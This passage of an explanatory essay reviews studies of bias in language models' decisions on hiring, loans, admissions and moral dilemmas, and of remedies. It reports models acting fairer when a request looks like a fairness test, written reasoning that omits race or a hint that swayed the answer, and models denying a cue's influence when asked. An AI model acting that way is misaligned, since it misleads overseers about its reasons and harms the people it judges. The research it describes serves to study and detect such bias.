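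The standard test gave the models one application under four names. They ranked all four equal every time and, when asked what the request was for, usually described it as a test of bias. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not show that the models treated race as a special case. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the comparison by mixing applications of different quality, and based their conclusions about ranking on these mixed sets. In those rankings, the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any racial difference they measured.

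A model could pass this audit and still fail Karvonen and Marks's, because Vohra and Ravikiran used short requests and signalled race only through names. Their result is good evidence that a name alone now makes little difference to these models. It doesn't show how the same models would respond to a company's culture page or a text in dialect.

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested models on 100 everyday moral dilemmas instead of applications. They recorded each model's choices without giving the person's race or sex, then gave this information either directly or through a logic puzzle the model had to solve. When the information was hidden in a puzzle, models switched 4.4 percentage points more often to the option that was worse for the person, and only 0.9 points more often to the one that was better.

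The table gives the rate of switches in the person's favour minus the rate of switches against them, averaged over 13 models. The researchers counted Muslims as a racial group.

| Group | Race stated | Race hidden in a puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | +3.9 | +0.3 |
| Black | +1.9 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | −0.1 | −5.1 |
| Muslim | +2.2 | −0.9 |
| White | +2.8 | −0.1 |

Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models behave fairly when a question looks like a fairness test and less fairly otherwise. The models almost always solved the puzzle, so confusion about who was who can't explain the change. But white people lost nearly as many points as Black people. The difference between the two groups was 0.9 points with the label and 1.3 without it, too small a change to show a return of racism against Black people. The result for Hispanic people is more worrying, because their gap behind white people grew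 from 2.9 points to 5. Shafiei and colleagues also found that having to solve a puzzle accounted for most of the change in the smaller models.

### Whose life counts for more

Some researchers ask models directly to choose whose death to prevent. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. For each model, they then gave every outcome a number, its *utility*, choosing the numbers that best predicted the model's choices. If saving a life in one country has a utility of 2 and saving a life in another has a utility of 1, the exchange rate between them is two to one.

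The news article *Are AI models racist?* reports a blogger's calculation that GPT-5 valued a white person's life at a twentieth of a non-white person's. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that this figure describes a fixed value of the model. They put similar choices to five other models, sometimes as bare questions and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate between the two across these contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For the most changeable 5 per cent of pairs, it was more than 38 times the lowest, averaged across the models.

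Trhlik and colleagues compared lives in seven regions of the world rather than lives of different races, but their results still show that a ratio of twenty to one from a single way of asking is weak evidence. The instability is itself a concern, because a model whose weighting of lives changes between a school essay and a Reddit post is not following a principle that everyone's life counts equally.

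A test that only asks a model to choose between two groups can also record it as neutral when it is easier to sway towards one of them. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two groups to save from death. The groups differed in size and in nationality, sex, age, wealth or handedness. The researchers added a short cue favouring one group, such as the user's own preference, and then the same cue favouring the other. On average, these cues moved the models' choices by 15 percentage points. In 44 per cent of the conditions where a model had shown no clear preference, it was easier to sway towards one group than the other.

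### Reasons that leave race out

Reading a model's reasons would be an easier check than an audit if the reasons were complete. Miles Turpin and colleagues cast doubt on their completeness in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, they added text suggesting a particular answer to a question, and the models gave that answer more often but did not mention the suggestion in their written reasoning. Later researchers found models that used a hint while denying they had seen one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, but someone checking for racial bias still needs to know about such omissions.

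Karvonen and Marks also found that a model's reasoning can omit the influence of race. They collected 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and its reasoning never acknowledged either factor. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was only moderately correlated with bias in the answer, with correlations mostly below 0.6, so looking for prejudice in the reasoning can mislead in other ways too.

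Asking the model afterwards what affected its judgement is no better. In Blandfort and colleagues' experiment, a cue sometimes shifted a model's judgement in the opposite direction to the one intended. When they asked about such cases, the model identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference 78 per cent of the time.

These findings matter because models write many of the reasoned verdicts that developers now use in training. If race influences a model's decision but the model gives the applicant's experience as the reason, the next model learns both the biased verdict and a respectable reason for it. The same would happen to a deputy head who studied a binder in which "attitude" stood in for race.

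### Searching for biases that nobody has named

Each test described so far began with someone choosing to look for bias by race, sex or another familiar category. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tried to automate that choice. Their program shows a language model 30 files and asks it which features might sway a decision. For each suggestion, it rewrites hundreds or thousands of files in two versions, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes it or plays it down. It applies McNemar's test to the split pairs, as in the school's audit. It then checks the reasoning in those pairs and reports the feature as an unmentioned bias if the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of them.

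In a test of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, the program changed only a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one version, but treated good credit as outweighing them in the other. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Among the biases that the models didn't mention, all those about sex favoured women, and all those about race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The program also found biases that earlier researchers had not looked for. One model favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job didn't require it. Some models favoured loan applicants who wrote formally or had better English.

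Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer unmentioned biases, partly because it mentioned race so often. On one race-related feature, it mentioned race in 67.5 per cent of its answers, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In admissions it counted an applicant's background as an advantage, but in lending it described the same kind of fact as irrelevant. Mentioning race doesn't make a decision fair, but it gives a rejected applicant stated reasoning to challenge.

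### What each remedy requires

The remedies differ in what somebody has to supply before they can work.

| Remedy | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated principle | A sentence saying that race does not count | It can fail when the request contains realistic details |
| Contrast pairs in training | Cases that differ only in race, with the same fair verdict on both | The model may learn to ignore only the clue that the pairs vary |
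| Internal editing | Texts labelled by race, and access to the model's internal numbers | It may remove race where race is relevant |
| Outside audit | Paired cases, and permission to test the model | It detects a gap but does not close it |

In GPT-3.5, training on human ratings reduced open prejudice but not prejudice about dialect. By inference, contrast pairs that change only a name could have a similarly narrow effect, so a careful trainer would also vary the person's dialect, college and street.

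All four remedies in the table depend on someone having named race as an illicit factor. The automated search doesn't need a person to suggest race or religion before testing for it, but it can test only the features that a language model suggests. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain features, the search caught 85 per cent of these planted biases.

The program also cannot determine which of the factors it finds are illicit. A bank might argue that good English helps a borrower understand a contract, and a critic might reply that the bank is using English as a proxy for national origin. The split pairs would be the same in either case, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgement to the people who use their program. The search removes the need to suspect a factor in advance, but someone still has to decide that the factor should not count before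 it makes sense to write a principle against it, train it away or edit it out.

The school could instead list the factors that may count and tell the model to use nothing else. In Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiment, committing to criteria in advance removed sex discrimination. The list would exclude race, Spanish and the clarinet without mentioning them. But if it included "attitude", the model could still read a Black girl's confession as calculating and a white boy's as sincere, and the school would discover this only by changing the race in the file.
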